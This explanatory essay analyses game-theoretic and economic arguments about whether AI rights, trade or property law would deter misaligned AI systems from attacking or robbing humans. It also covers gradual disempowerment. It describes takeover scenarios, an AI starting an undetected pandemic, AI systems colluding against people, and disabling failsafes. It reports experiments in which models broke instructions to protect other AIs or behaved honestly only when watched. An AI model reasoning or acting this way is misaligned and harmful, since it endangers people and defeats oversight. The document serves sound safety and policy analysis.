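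Threatening AI systems with punishment does not help, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. Better defenses might help. If a surprise attack gained only 2,500, neither side would want to break a peace worth 3,000. Salib and Goldstein assume that attack has the advantage, but they acknowledge that other games could describe the situation. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

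### Why a right not to be harmed changes little

An obvious remedy is to forbid people to delete an AI system or change its goals without its consent. Its owner could still make it work all day, or leave it with little computing power by giving nearly all the chips to its successor. Salib and Goldstein suppose that when humans exploit the system and it obeys, this protection raises the system's payoff from 0 to 1,500 and cuts the humans' payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. The system then prefers obeying to a war that would give it 1,000, and humans prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone.

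This peace is fragile. Humans have to give up more than 1,000, or the system will fight. The transfer also has to be less than 2,000, because otherwise humans would rather leave the system alone, and it would then gain most by attacking. If a successful surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer meets both conditions. Oddly, humans in the model become less safe if they grow kinder and stop exploiting the system.

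The promise is also hard to believe. The owner loses whatever the right gives the system, so the owner always has a reason to want the right repealed. A system that expects repeal is again in the situation shown in the first table.

### How small trades could outweigh a war

A trade can leave both sides better off. Suppose a seller values some goods at 1 and a buyer values them at 6. At a price of 3, both end up with 3. Without a court, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets 5 in the model, and the seller gets 0. A seller who takes the money and keeps the goods also gets 5. Both expect to be cheated, so they don't trade, and each ends up with 1. If a court makes cheats pay compensation and costs, a cheat gets only 2, and both sides do best by keeping the bargain.

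Humans and AI systems could not simply sign a contract not to attack each other, because after an attack the losing side would have no court to enforce it. But they could sign ordinary contracts. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine in exchange for computing power for its own project. A court could enforce that deal, and the two sides could go on to make more.

Each side gains 3 from every trade, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a surprise attack. An attack ends the trading, so Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides would rather keep trading. Contracts create wealth, whereas a right not to be harmed moves it from one side to the other.

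Contract rights depend on the other rights. If anyone could confiscate what an AI system earned, its contracts would be worthless. If anyone could destroy it without paying damages, an offer to trade would be closer to a threat. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of the merchants it imprisoned. Foreigners who had lent those merchants money couldn't recover it and became reluctant to trade with Portugal.

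Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading have less religious conflict today. In a randomized trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as linking it with conflict. But Britain and Germany traded heavily before 1914 and went to war anyway. All this evidence also concerns people, who cannot copy themselves or become many times more capable within a year, as AI systems might.

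Even with the new rights, war remains a possible outcome in the model, because each side's best reply is to attack if it expects the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore want governments to grant the rights early, before AI systems are dangerous. People could exploit weak systems, and paying the systems instead would be a believable sign of peaceful intentions because it is costly.

### How much the future has to count

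Textbooks on game theory give a simple condition for cooperation in a repeated game. Suppose cheating a cooperative partner pays 5, cooperation pays 3 a round, and conflict pays 1 a round. A player who cheats once faces conflict in every later round. Let *d* be the weight a player puts on the next round compared with this one, so that *d* = 0.9 means that a reward in the next round counts for 90% as much as one today. Endless cooperation is worth 3/(1 − *d*), and cheating is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperation is at least as good when

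*d* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

So the future must have a weight of one half or more. That condition is easy to meet, but in the model of AI rights the prize for attacking is 5,000, and each trade is worth only 3. If both sides value each trade at 99.9% of the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3/0.001, or 3,000, and attacking is better. For trading to be better, the weight has to be above 99.94%. Salib and Goldstein leave such discounting out and write that adding it would generally just mean that more trades are necessary. That is true only above this threshold, because below it even an endless series of trades is worth less than attacking.

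Frequent trades make the threshold easier to meet, because little time passes between them. If both sides discount the future by 5% a year, 86 trades a year are enough. If each side also sees a 50% chance every year that trading will end for some other reason, such as the AI system no longer needing people, they need about 1,240. So peace depends on both sides trading often and expecting to continue.

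The model also gives an attacker a total of 5,000 whenever it attacks, as if it lost all its earlier earnings from trade. A real winner would keep those earnings and might seize the loser's as well, so only future trade should restrain it. Suppose an AI system has made 1,667 trades and expects to need people for 1,000 more. Those are worth 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 from attacking, so it gains more by attacking, however long it has traded peacefully. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their result requires a game with no fixed last round. But if AI systems keep improving, both sides may be able to foresee the last round.

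### When one side is growing stronger

The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why rational states fight when a deal would spare both the losses of war. As *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* summarizes his answer, states hide how strong and determined they are, and they cannot always bind themselves to keep a bargain. This second difficulty, the commitment problem, gets much worse when power shifts. A side that is about to become weaker may attack because it doesn't trust its opponent to keep its promises once it is stronger. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that such preventive wars share a mechanism with other failures of commitment.

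In this illustrative example, humans and an AI system dispute a prize worth 1 in each of ten periods. Humans would win a war with probability 0.6 now, but only 0.2 from the next period on. The winner takes the prize for all remaining periods, and the damage from the war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1 per period.

If humans fight now, they can expect a total of 10 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 5.0. If they wait, the AI system can expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 per period from war, so it will not honor a deal that gives it less. That leaves humans at most 0.3 per period after the first. Even if they take the whole prize in the first period, peace is worth only 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 to them, which is less than 5.0, so they attack.

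| Number of periods | Humans fight now | Best peace the AI system will later honor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

The war is wasteful because humans can expect 5.0 from it and the AI system 3.0, while a peaceful split of 6 and 4 would be better for both. But once the AI system is stronger, it could get 6.3 by fighting over the last nine periods, so humans can't rely on its promise to settle for 4. With only two periods, peace holds because humans' later weakness doesn't last long enough to matter. The repeated game had the opposite result, with a longer future favoring peace, because the two sides there stayed equally strong.

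A gradual shift in power is less dangerous. If humans' chance of winning fell by 0.04 per period instead of dropping at once, the AI system could expect only 9 × 0.34 = 3.1 from a war starting in the second period. A peace it would honor could then leave humans with 6.9, compared with 5.0 from fighting now. Humans would have to give the system a little more each period as it grew stronger, but no single step would be worth a war. The risk of war therefore depends on how fast AI systems gain power over humans, as well as on how powerful they eventually become.

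Salib and Goldstein reply that contract rights avoid the problem of shifting power because trade makes both sides richer. Whether these rights do so depends on how much trade adds and who gets the gains. Suppose that in the ten-period example, peaceful trade adds to the prize every period and war ends the trade. If humans receive all the gains, trade has to add more than 13% to make peace the better choice for them. If the two sides share the gains equally, it has to add more than 26%, and if the AI system takes nine-tenths, more than 130%. A stronger AI system may well be able to demand that share.

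They also propose duties to slow the shift. The law could forbid AI systems to improve their own abilities without human oversight, copy themselves freely, or buy weapons and political influence. It could also require them to disclose what they use their computing power for. Since most violations would do no immediate harm, penalties would depend on how far a violation moved the system towards being uncontrollable. Fines could deter a system that owned property, because it would have something to lose. The proposal would deny AI systems a general right to privacy, because people who cannot judge a system's strength are more likely to fight it.

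In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein is less confident that humans and AI systems could strike credible bargains, because AI abilities may jump suddenly and are hard to measure. He suggests capping improvements in those abilities and letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions. In their joint article, he and Salib make no strong recommendation on political rights. They note that non-citizens cannot vote in many elections, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their contract and property rights become worthless.

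Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could make things worse if a system of moderate power used its earnings to become strong enough to win easily. They think the benefit outweighs this risk because they expect war almost at once without rights, and they argue that rights would at worst delay it. But a delay could leave humans much worse off. In the ten-period example, it cuts their chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.2. And if war without rights is only fairly likely, rather than practically certain, granting rights could raise the overall risk.

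### What people could still sell

The argument also fails if people have nothing left to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect human labor to stay valuable for longer than many people think, because of comparative advantage. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice still hires Betty, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost work.

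An AI system could be in Alice's position if it wanted to find as many prime numbers as possible and was short of chips. It could maintain its own servers better than any person could, but controlling the robots would take up chips it could use to find primes. It might instead pay people to do the maintenance, perhaps with vaccine formulas that take it little computation to produce. Paying people could remain worthwhile however capable the system became.

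Whether contract and property rights would prevent conflict depends on what the AI system is short of. People don't need AI chips to live, but they do need energy. Salib and Goldstein concede that a system short of energy might seize the power supply and leave people to starve. They hope that a very capable system would end the energy shortage, for example by building fusion reactors, and then be short only of chips.

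Comparative advantage shows that trading is better than not trading. It does not show that trading is better than robbery. Suppose a technician's work saves an AI system computing time worth $50 a day, while the land and electricity she uses could run chips worth $80 a day. If she owns them, the system does well to hire her. If it could take them at little cost, it would be $30 a day better off without her. In that case her safety depends on property law or on the cost of war, not on her skills. (AI systems might want property law for their dealings with one another, which is a separate argument.)

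Salib and Goldstein suggest keeping war unattractive by investing in defense, including off switches that work only some of the time. They also raise the idea of a "dead hand", a device that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if an AI system took over. Losing those chips would hurt the system far more than it would hurt people, who could manage with older computers. But the AI system could try to disable the device before attacking, and a false alarm could destroy a valuable industry in peacetime.

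### Wars through proxies, and whether firms would build such systems

Both questions came up in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), a podcast interview about the paper. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided fighting each other directly, but they armed opposite sides in wars such as Angola's. An AI system might likewise keep trading with rich countries while paying one side in a poor country's civil war to seize mines or power stations.

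A model with only two players can't represent such a war, because it treats humans as a single player that either keeps all its trade or loses all of it. In reality, the countries that profit from trading with the system might not want to give up that trade to help the victims. Salib and Goldstein's proposed ban on buying weapons and influence, along with the duty to disclose, would address part of the problem. But a regulator could trace a payment to an arms dealer more easily than advice to a general, and each government would have to enforce the rules against a system it was making money from.

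The rights also reduce what a company earns from a system it has built. Suppose a system costs $1 billion to train and would earn $1.5 billion. Without these rights, its owner makes a $500 million profit. If the system could leave and keep half its earnings, the company would get $750 million and lose $250 million. Salib and Goldstein agree that contracts mean splitting the profit, and they expect companies to share it with their less aligned systems only if the law requires it. They also argue that bargaining may be worth more to the owner than domination, even with a weak system. That is plausible for work that is hard to supervise, because an unwilling system could hide its best ideas. But a willing system would have to earn more than twice as much for the company to come out ahead after giving up half.

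If it didn't, companies might stop building systems whose goals are likely to differ from their owners', and invest in alignment instead. That would be good for safety, though by a different route than in the model. But companies might also move to countries that don't grant the rights, or design systems that narrowly avoid qualifying for them. Governments would have to coordinate, as they would over dangerous open-weight models.

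### What the argument takes for granted

The proposal is meant for AI systems that are misaligned but gain from trade. A system that wants more computing power can buy it, but one that wants people not to exist, or wants everything under its own control, cannot get that through trade. The system also has to care enough about the future to give up a large gain today, and its training might not make it that patient.

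People and AI systems must also be close enough in strength that both would lose a lot in a war. If people are much stronger, they will be tempted to take back the rights, and if AI systems are much stronger, they won't need them. Rights could help for a long time if progress is slow, but only for a few months if AI systems rapidly improve themselves.

Finally, both sides have to obey the courts, even when they lose. A fine deters an AI system only if somebody can collect it. People would have to let the system keep its property even after it had grown very rich, and governments have not always respected foreigners' property. Mexico took over foreign oil companies' assets in 1938, judging that control of the oil mattered more than good relations with the owners. An AI system that knew of such cases might doubt that its own property was safe.

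Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on many transactions but does not require many AI systems. They treat all AI systems as one player, and they think this might be literally true when the first highly capable system appears, since a million copies with the same goals could act as one. Their argument would apply to a single AI system that was not yet able to defeat humanity.

Dividing the trade among many systems could weaken the incentive not to attack. One system that expects 1,667 more trades has about 5,000 to lose by attacking, but if 1,667 systems each expect one trade, each has only 3 to lose. Each would also be weaker and so less likely to win, unless a single engineered virus was enough. On the other hand, many systems competing to sell vaccines would have to offer people better terms. In the ten-period example, that could determine whether trade has to add 130% to the prize or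 only 13%.

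## Test the argument that AI systems would uphold property law for their own sake

Salib and Goldstein expect AI systems to keep the peace because they want to go on trading with people, so their argument weakens once people have nothing left to sell. Another argument is that people would be safe even then if there were many AI systems, because those systems would need property law to deal with one another, and people would keep their land, savings and shares under the same law.

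### Hanson's country for retirement

In 2009 Robin Hanson asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they would like in the future. Most wanted weak ones that were short, stupid and easy to kill. Hanson thought this was a mistake. He argued that people who have to emigrate look for a country where they can earn a living and the law keeps thieves in check. They don't look for sickly inhabitants or choose a country by reading surveys of national values. Once machines are far more capable than people, the choice is more like picking a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they care most about whether the locals will respect their savings.

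Hanson's argument holds only if AI systems keep the peace with people under the same law they use among themselves. A pensioner living abroad is safe partly because the courts that protect her flat also protect the locals' homes. If foreigners had separate courts, the locals could weaken those courts at no risk to themselves.

In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson compares his approach with an ideal described by the philosopher David Chalmers, in which people prove that AI systems, and every system those systems build, will always have benign values. Hanson thinks it would be much easier and safer for older generations to pay younger ones, under enforceable contracts, to preserve particular loyalties. He is probably right that such a proof is out of reach, since nobody can prove anything similar about today's neural networks. But enforcing the contracts requires courts, which the younger generation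 will eventually run.

### Assadi's premises

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that selfish AI systems might keep one law for everybody. He works for Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories, so he has a commercial interest in continued AI development. Daniel Filan (2026) questioned him on nearly every step of the argument in episode *48* of his podcast AXRP. Assadi would give property rights to AI systems whose goals stay fairly constant across situations, which he thinks rules out the models of early 2026. These systems could earn wages, refuse work, make contracts and own land or shares.

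His argument has five premises:

1. A complex economy collapses without secure property.
2. If AI systems robbed humanity, other owners would fear being next, and would work and invest less.
3. There will be many AI systems of different abilities, and most will have reason to fear being next.
4. They will have no better rule to switch to, such as property rights for AI systems only.
5. By the time AI systems could overthrow human property law, they will own a lot under it themselves.

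If all five are true, an AI system that cares nothing for people still loses more than it gains by robbing them. Property law could then hold without affection, shared values or a balance of force. Assadi does not think property law rests on instinct either, since hunter-gatherers typically make successful hunters share their kills and sometimes murder those who refuse.

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) imagines an AI system of roughly human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it steals, the authorities may switch it off, and it would get no more paperclips. If it can own property, it can earn money and buy them. Barnett thinks that only a small share of possible goals, such as a desire to steal for its own sake, would make a system immune to this incentive.

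Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that a system might get more paperclips by working lawfully and committing crimes that nobody detects. In his example, an AI could double its wealth if certain people died in a pandemic, and it would have a 40% chance of getting caught if it started one. Even if it lost everything when caught, it would end up with 1.2 times its original wealth on average. A system that cared only about the average would therefore start the pandemic unless the chance of getting caught was above 50%.

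Barnett had already pointed out that people also want different things, yet mostly live together peacefully. Byrnes thinks this is because nearly all people badly want to fit in, and he sees no reason to expect the same of AI. Byrnes's pandemic example also points to a gap in Assadi's second premise, because people won't learn that property is unsafe if they don't know that an AI caused the pandemic.

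### Whether robbing one group frightens the rest

Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's property, which is worth about $1 trillion. They could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. He thinks the main reason is that everyone else would wonder who was next. Filan offers two other reasons: Alaskans would fight back, and people in other states are in much the same position as Alaskans. But a superhuman AI may not see itself as being in the same position as an unemployed human.

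The historical evidence for the first premise comes mainly from Russia, where the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories after 1917. Assadi told Filan that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, and that Moscow and Petrograd (now St. Petersburg) lost almost 60% of their population. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation explains only part of the collapse. The Bolsheviks also took property from the people who ran the farms and factories. If machines did all the work, taking property from humans who only collected rent would not directly stop production, so any damage would have to come from the fear it caused among AI systems.

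Robbery sometimes does cause that kind of fear. When Portugal's Inquisition seized merchants' assets, the merchants' foreign lenders became wary of trading there. But in other cases, most owners have felt safe while their neighbors lost everything. White Americans had secure property for generations while the law let them own Black people. Nazi Germany robbed its Jewish citizens, who had held property under the same law as everyone else, and other Germans went on buying houses and investing in firms.

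Assadi attributes extermination of that kind to irrational ideology, which he thinks is not the usual worry about AI. He may be right about the motive, but his second premise requires bystanders to become afraid whatever the robber's motive. His own example is the German pastor Martin Niemöller, who at first supported Hitler and became a dissident only when the regime turned on Christians of Jewish ancestry. The persecution did spread, as the argument predicts, but Niemöller did not expect it to, so the prospect did not deter him from supporting Hitler at first.

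The Cherokee are a closer test, because they had treaties with the United States and had partly joined its economy. Thomas Jefferson's policy was to persuade Native Americans to farm as white Americans did, so that they would need much less land and the government could take the rest. The Cherokee adopted modern farming and set up a government similar to the American one. White settlers invaded their land anyway, and Andrew Jackson's administration broke the treaties. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but Georgia ignored the ruling, and in 1838 the army drove most of the Cherokee west.

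Assadi argues that this was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because other tribes stopped trusting American promises and fought costly wars. That supports a narrower version of his premise. Owners who thought they belonged to the same category as the victims felt threatened, but landowners in Boston did not conclude that their own titles were in danger.

### Tasmania

Assadi finds Tasmania the hardest case to explain away, and calls it the most plausible one he knows in which robbers gained by taking everything. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and he says its small population gradually lost much of its technology, though anthropologists dispute how much. British settlers arrived around 1800, killed many of the Aboriginal Tasmanians in a colonial war and removed most of the survivors to a smaller island, where many died. Descendants of the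 Aboriginal Tasmanians still live in Tasmania.

Assadi sees two differences between the Tasmanian case and the future he expects. The British had far more advanced technology than the Tasmanians from their first meeting, whereas he expects people and AI systems to have worked together for years before the gap becomes that large. The Tasmanians and the British also never shared a system of property, and he says there were no Tasmanian authorities to negotiate with.

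The claim about negotiation is doubtful. In the early 1830s George Augustus Robinson, working for the colonial government, persuaded many of the surviving Aboriginal Tasmanians to leave with him, but they had no one who could make the colony keep its promises. Settlers' land titles remained valid throughout, so the British could respect one another's property while ignoring everyone else's. The first difference is more convincing, but it depends on progress being gradual.

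### Which systems would fear being next

Filan suggested that AI systems could rob only those who produce nothing. Assadi replied by imagining weak, medium and strong AI systems. The weak ones are useful today, but later models will make them obsolete, and they will then be living on their savings, just as humans are. If they help to establish a rule that owners who don't work lose their property, they will be the next to lose theirs.

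Filan pointed out that AI progress might reach a limit, after which the best systems would have nothing to fear. Assadi thinks those systems could still need the others. Suppose the best systems do 60% of the work and weaker ones do 40%. If the best systems rob humanity, the weaker ones may refuse to work for the same wages. The best systems could instead destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers, an option that human conquerors don't have. Assadi replies that the weaker systems could wreck those computers first, and that small, cheap models may always be better value for simple, repetitive jobs.

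The systems' fear of losing their own property later also has to outweigh what they would gain by robbing people. Suppose people own a share *h* of all property, and AI systems own the rest. If the systems take everything people own and divide it in proportion to what each system already has, each one's wealth grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *h*). If the robbery also gives each system an extra chance *p* of losing everything later, its expected wealth is (1 − *p*)/(1 − *h*) times what it was. So robbery increases a system's expected wealth whenever *p* is less than *h*.

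| People's share of all property | Each AI system's wealth after the robbery | Extra risk needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 times | 90% |
| 50% | 2 times | 50% |
| 10% | 1.11 times | 10% |
| 1% | 1.01 times | 1% |

This ignores the cost of fighting and any fall in production, both of which would make robbery less attractive. But it shows that Assadi's argument works best once people own little. The dangerous period is earlier, if AI systems become strong enough to win while people still own nearly everything. That is a reason to let AI systems acquire property before they are that strong, as Assadi proposes, and to worry about rapid progress, which could make them that strong before they had earned much.

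### People as an easy group to single out

A rule that protected the property of all AI systems, including obsolete ones, but not of humans would give the A systems the insurance they want. They would accept it only if they believed the robbery would stop at humans, which is easier to believe because the line between humans and machines is unusually clear. A rule that allowed robbing obsolete owners could spread to other owners, since obsolescence is a matter of degree.

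Assadi doubts that AI systems would unite along this line. Most natural divisions between groups don't lead to war, and he thinks mixed coalitions of people and AI systems opposing one another are at least as likely. He also argues that denying AI systems rights would itself create the division. Slave revolts have often led to massacres of free people, and in 1804 Haiti's ruler Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the remaining French.

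Byrnes disagrees in a reply under Barnett's essay. If AI systems don't care about people, he writes, they could all gain by agreeing to wipe people out and take their property, and he expects very competent systems to be able to make such an agreement work. The table above supports part of this, since each system gains something even when people own little. However, the gain could be small, and any system that expected the agreement to break down would have a reason to stay out.

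Shared financial interests can also make it harder to separate human property from AI property. If an AI-run bank has lent money against a farmer's land, confiscating the land hurts the bank. If people and AI systems own shares in the same companies, an attack that disrupts those companies hurts both. But this protection is limited, because a thief could leave the bank's loan in place and transfer the farm to an AI owner who keeps up the payments. A thief could also easily cancel only the shares held by people. The deterrent would be other owners' belief that their shares might be cancelled next.

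### If some systems stop needing the law

AI systems need property law only as long as they cannot reliably make and keep agreements without it. Assadi does not expect that need to disappear, because even perfectly rational parties face the commitment problem, and they cannot solve it by exchanging code because neural networks are too hard to read. Two parties could jointly design a third AI to enforce their treaty, but one might hide a back door in it, and a less capable party might be unable to find it.

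A group of systems could still become much better at coordinating than everyone else. People coordinate much better than animals, and we don't trade with ants. The writer Katja Grace has argued that this is mainly because we can't communicate with them, since ants could do useful work such as cleaning pipes if they understood an offer. AI systems can already talk to people. Assadi adds that Amazon coordinates far better than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but doesn't take his stall.

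Filan was not satisfied with this, because future AI systems may depend on arrangements that people can't understand, as ants can't understand a company. He gave the example of simulating a potential partner in detail before trusting it. He also noted that pigs can presumably understand "don't kill me", yet people eat them. Assadi answered that animals don't refrain from killing either, and that few people have thought about how their treatment of animals might influence what more powerful beings do to people, whereas AI systems will know that better ones are coming. That is plausible for systems that expect successors. But Filan noted that vegetarians are a minority even among people who work on AI risk, who have thought about being the weaker party. This informal evidence suggests that knowing you might become the weaker party changes behavior less than the argument requires.

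Amazon is also a weak comparison, because the police and courts would stop it from taking the stall. Without them, the ice cream seller's safety would depend on whether Amazon wanted the stall.

Assadi agrees that his proposal would fail if one AI, or a closely coordinated group, quickly outgrew the rest of the world economy. He puts the chance of a "software intelligence explosion" at 5 to 10%. His reasoning relies on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below 1. He thinks there is about an even chance that *r* has been above 1 in recent AI research, but he expects it to be lower during an explosion, when the supply of chips would be fixed and AI systems would have to generate their own data.

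The estimates behind *r* are very noisy, as he says. He told Filan that the risk of extinction or human enslavement would be roughly 5 to 10% if governments followed his advice, and perhaps twice as high if they didn't. Anyone who thinks an intelligence explosion is likely should expect much less from property law.

### Taxes instead of theft

Assadi's argument is about total expropriation, but most conquerors have chosen to take less than everything. The British left some Indian princes with their lands, and Aztec royalty became Spanish nobles. In a story Assadi told Filan, the Mongols planned to kill the Chinese and turn their fields into pasture until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to collect taxes instead. These cases give more reason to expect survival than to expect keeping one's wealth.

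Suppose an AI-run government takes everything that human property earns each year, plus 2% of its value. Half of the property is gone after 34 years and 87% after a century. No single year's tax would look like theft, and governments routinely tax property without causing a panic. AI systems would object to a tax that might later apply to them, such as one on all idle owners, but they might not object to one that applied only to people.

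Assadi largely accepts this. He called Jefferson's plan, under which the Cherokee might have kept about a tenth of their land, economically rational though not necessarily just. He also expects some owners to lose property in future wars and revolutions, even if his proposal succeeds. The harm from such losses depends on what people have left. A family with a large fortune can lose 90% of it and still live well, while a family with a small farm may starve after the same loss. People could therefore gain more from guarantees of the land, food and energy they need than from equal protection for everything they own.

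### Building the rules in from the start

Granting rights is one way to give AI systems a stake in the law. Assadi thinks it would also push companies to work on alignment, because a system that controlled its own wages would repay its training costs only if it wanted to. Filan objected that anyone who could train a system to hand over its wages could also train it to respect people, so property law would add little protection. Assadi answered that the first systems may be easy to align but later generations may drift from their makers' intentions, and property law would then protect people.

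Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a more controlled approach in 2025. They argue that general intelligence may first emerge from many narrower agents working together, in which case testing each agent separately would miss the danger. They would have agents deal with one another in artificial markets partly or wholly closed off from the real economy, with auditable records, a lasting reputation for each agent and human oversight. A designer could write the rules so that an agent that stole from a person could no longer trade with anyone in the market.

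People choose the rules of such a market, whereas Assadi's prediction relies on AI systems finding the rules useful. But the market depends on agents staying inside it. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation found a way to communicate. Companies would also be tempted to open the market to the outside, since an agent that can't book a real flight is worth less to customers.

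Legal scholars including Cullen O'Keefe have proposed designing AI agents to obey the law even when their owners order them to break it. This addresses a danger that Assadi's argument leaves out, a ruler whose AI police and soldiers would carry out any order. It doesn't rely on self-interest, so it could work even for an agent that expected to get away with a crime. But developers would have to succeed in training agents to do this. Byrnes made a similar point to Barnett, that if we can make AI systems that inherently don't want to pollute or start pandemics, we could make ones that don't want to own property. An agent that obeys every law would also help confiscate people's homes if a legislature passed a law requiring it.

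### When the enforcers are AI systems too

Filan worried that one robbery could set off others. If each of 100 AI systems independently has a 0.5% chance of seizing someone's property, there is a 39% chance that at least one will do so, and the others then have less reason to hold back. Assadi suggested that AI systems might police one another because they all benefit from secure property.

Each system would also prefer that others do the policing. Suppose each of the 100 systems would lose 2 units of security if humans were robbed, and stopping the robbery would take resources worth 10 units. Together they would lose 200, so stopping it is well worth it for the group, but a system acting alone would spend 10 to save 2. They could solve this by funding a common police force. That force would need to be stronger than any likely robber, and humans would then depend on its willingness to protect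 owners who had little to offer it.

AI judges might also favor AI claimants. In the experiments on peer preservation, models from six developers sometimes broke their instructions in order to protect other AI systems. Nobody knows whether that tendency would affect a dispute over land, but governments can find out before they rely on AI courts. They could give an AI judge pairs of cases that differ only in whether the claimant is a person or an AI system, and compare the rulings. The judge would have to be unaware of the test, because some of the models in those experiments behaved honestly only when they believed people were watching.

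People could keep the final decisions for themselves, for example by requiring a human court to approve any seizure of a person's home. But the court would still need somebody to carry out its orders. In 1832 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in the Cherokee's favor, and the officials who could have enforced the ruling did nothing.

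## Count the harms that competition causes without any attack

Police, weapons and courts protect people from AI systems that attack or steal, but people could lose control of their future even if no system does either. Suppose the largest employer in a town replaces its workers with AI, the council replaces its officials and the newspaper replaces its reporters. Each system obeys its owner, each change saves money, and nobody breaks a law. But the townspeople can no longer go on strike, refuse to enforce an unfair rule or easily find out what the mayor is doing.

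### Why economies and governments have needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen to a whole civilization. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting or boycotting a company, but more because none of them can function without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

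In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to workers. Companies sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and people have money mainly because companies need their work. If AI does the work, the money goes to the owners of the AI, who may spend it on data centers instead of coffee.

Governments need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, and those soldiers and officials can refuse orders. Governments that rely on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, depend less on taxpayers and tend to respond less to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect a government that taxed AI profits to be in a similar position. A government with AI police would also not have to worry about officers refusing orders.

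Harmful ideas have also needed people to spread them. A cult that starves its members eventually runs out of members, but AI systems could keep spreading its teachings. Culture has passed between machines in one small case. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a hostile, emotional personality called Sydney, and users and newspapers published the conversations. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting can make Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, behave the same way.

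Competition makes it hard to keep people involved, even for those who want to. In an industry with 3% profit margins, a company that has people approve its contracts loses money if this adds 5% to its costs, even if its managers and customers would prefer to keep them. Countries face similar pressure from rivals with AI-run armies and ministries. Students also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, so employers can't find staff and have to automate.

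Governments could restrain the companies, but companies can spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco firms did for decades. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but influence less and less of what happens, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get food, land and energy even though the economy is rich.

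### How people could get richer and still lose influence

According to *Superintelligence 17*, an online reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, machines that can cheaply replace people will push wages down to about the price of the machines. If an AI system can do a job for $2 an hour, few employers will pay a person $3. Comparative advantage may still guarantee people jobs, but not wages they can live on. The owners of capital, which includes AI, would receive all the income, so people would depend on what they own.

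Suppose people own half of all wealth, AI systems own the rest, and total wealth grows with the economy at 30% a year.

| What people own | Growth of their wealth per year | Their share after 10 years | Their share after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets that grow slowly | 3% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| Assets that grow with the economy, with some of the return spent on living | 26% | 37% | 27% |
| Assets that grow with the economy, with the whole return reinvested | 30% | 50% | 50% |

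If people's assets grow 3% a year while the economy grows 30%, their share after ten years is about a tenth of what it was, because (1.03/1.30)¹⁰ is about 0.097. If their assets grow with the economy and they reinvest everything, their share stays the same. Nobody breaks a law in either case. The people with slow-growing assets are 34% richer than when they started, but the economy is almost 14 times as large. If the prices of land and energy rise with the economy, their wealth buys only about a tenth as much of either as it did before.

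People who own only 4.9% of all wealth have some protection under Assadi's argument about property law, because AI systems would gain little by robbing them. But these people also have little say in what the economy produces.

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge argues that even today it is hard to follow the obvious advice to own a share of everything that grows. Nobody can buy a share of every startup, and pension funds that come close pass the money through many middlemen. Some of the fastest-growing businesses also need little outside capital, so they have no reason to sell shares. Many people own no shares at all, so most families could end up with nothing even if humanity as a whole kept a stable share.

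### Companies that produce for one another

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a 2021 post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes an economy that gradually stops serving people. Companies adopt AI tools that do their managers' work, and companies that hold back fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. People enjoy cheap goods and retire on generous terms, so it is hard to prove in court that the companies are doing any harm. By the time people realize that the companies' goals don't include human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

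Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, governments demand detailed reports, but the companies move to countries with looser rules, whose economies boom until stricter countries give in. The ending stays the same because the pressure to produce remains, no matter who takes each step. He concludes that aligning or shutting down particular systems would not be enough unless societies also reduced that pressure. In 2024 he gave a personal estimate of 50% for the chance that humanity would gradually hand over control and die out as a result, on top of other risks from AI.

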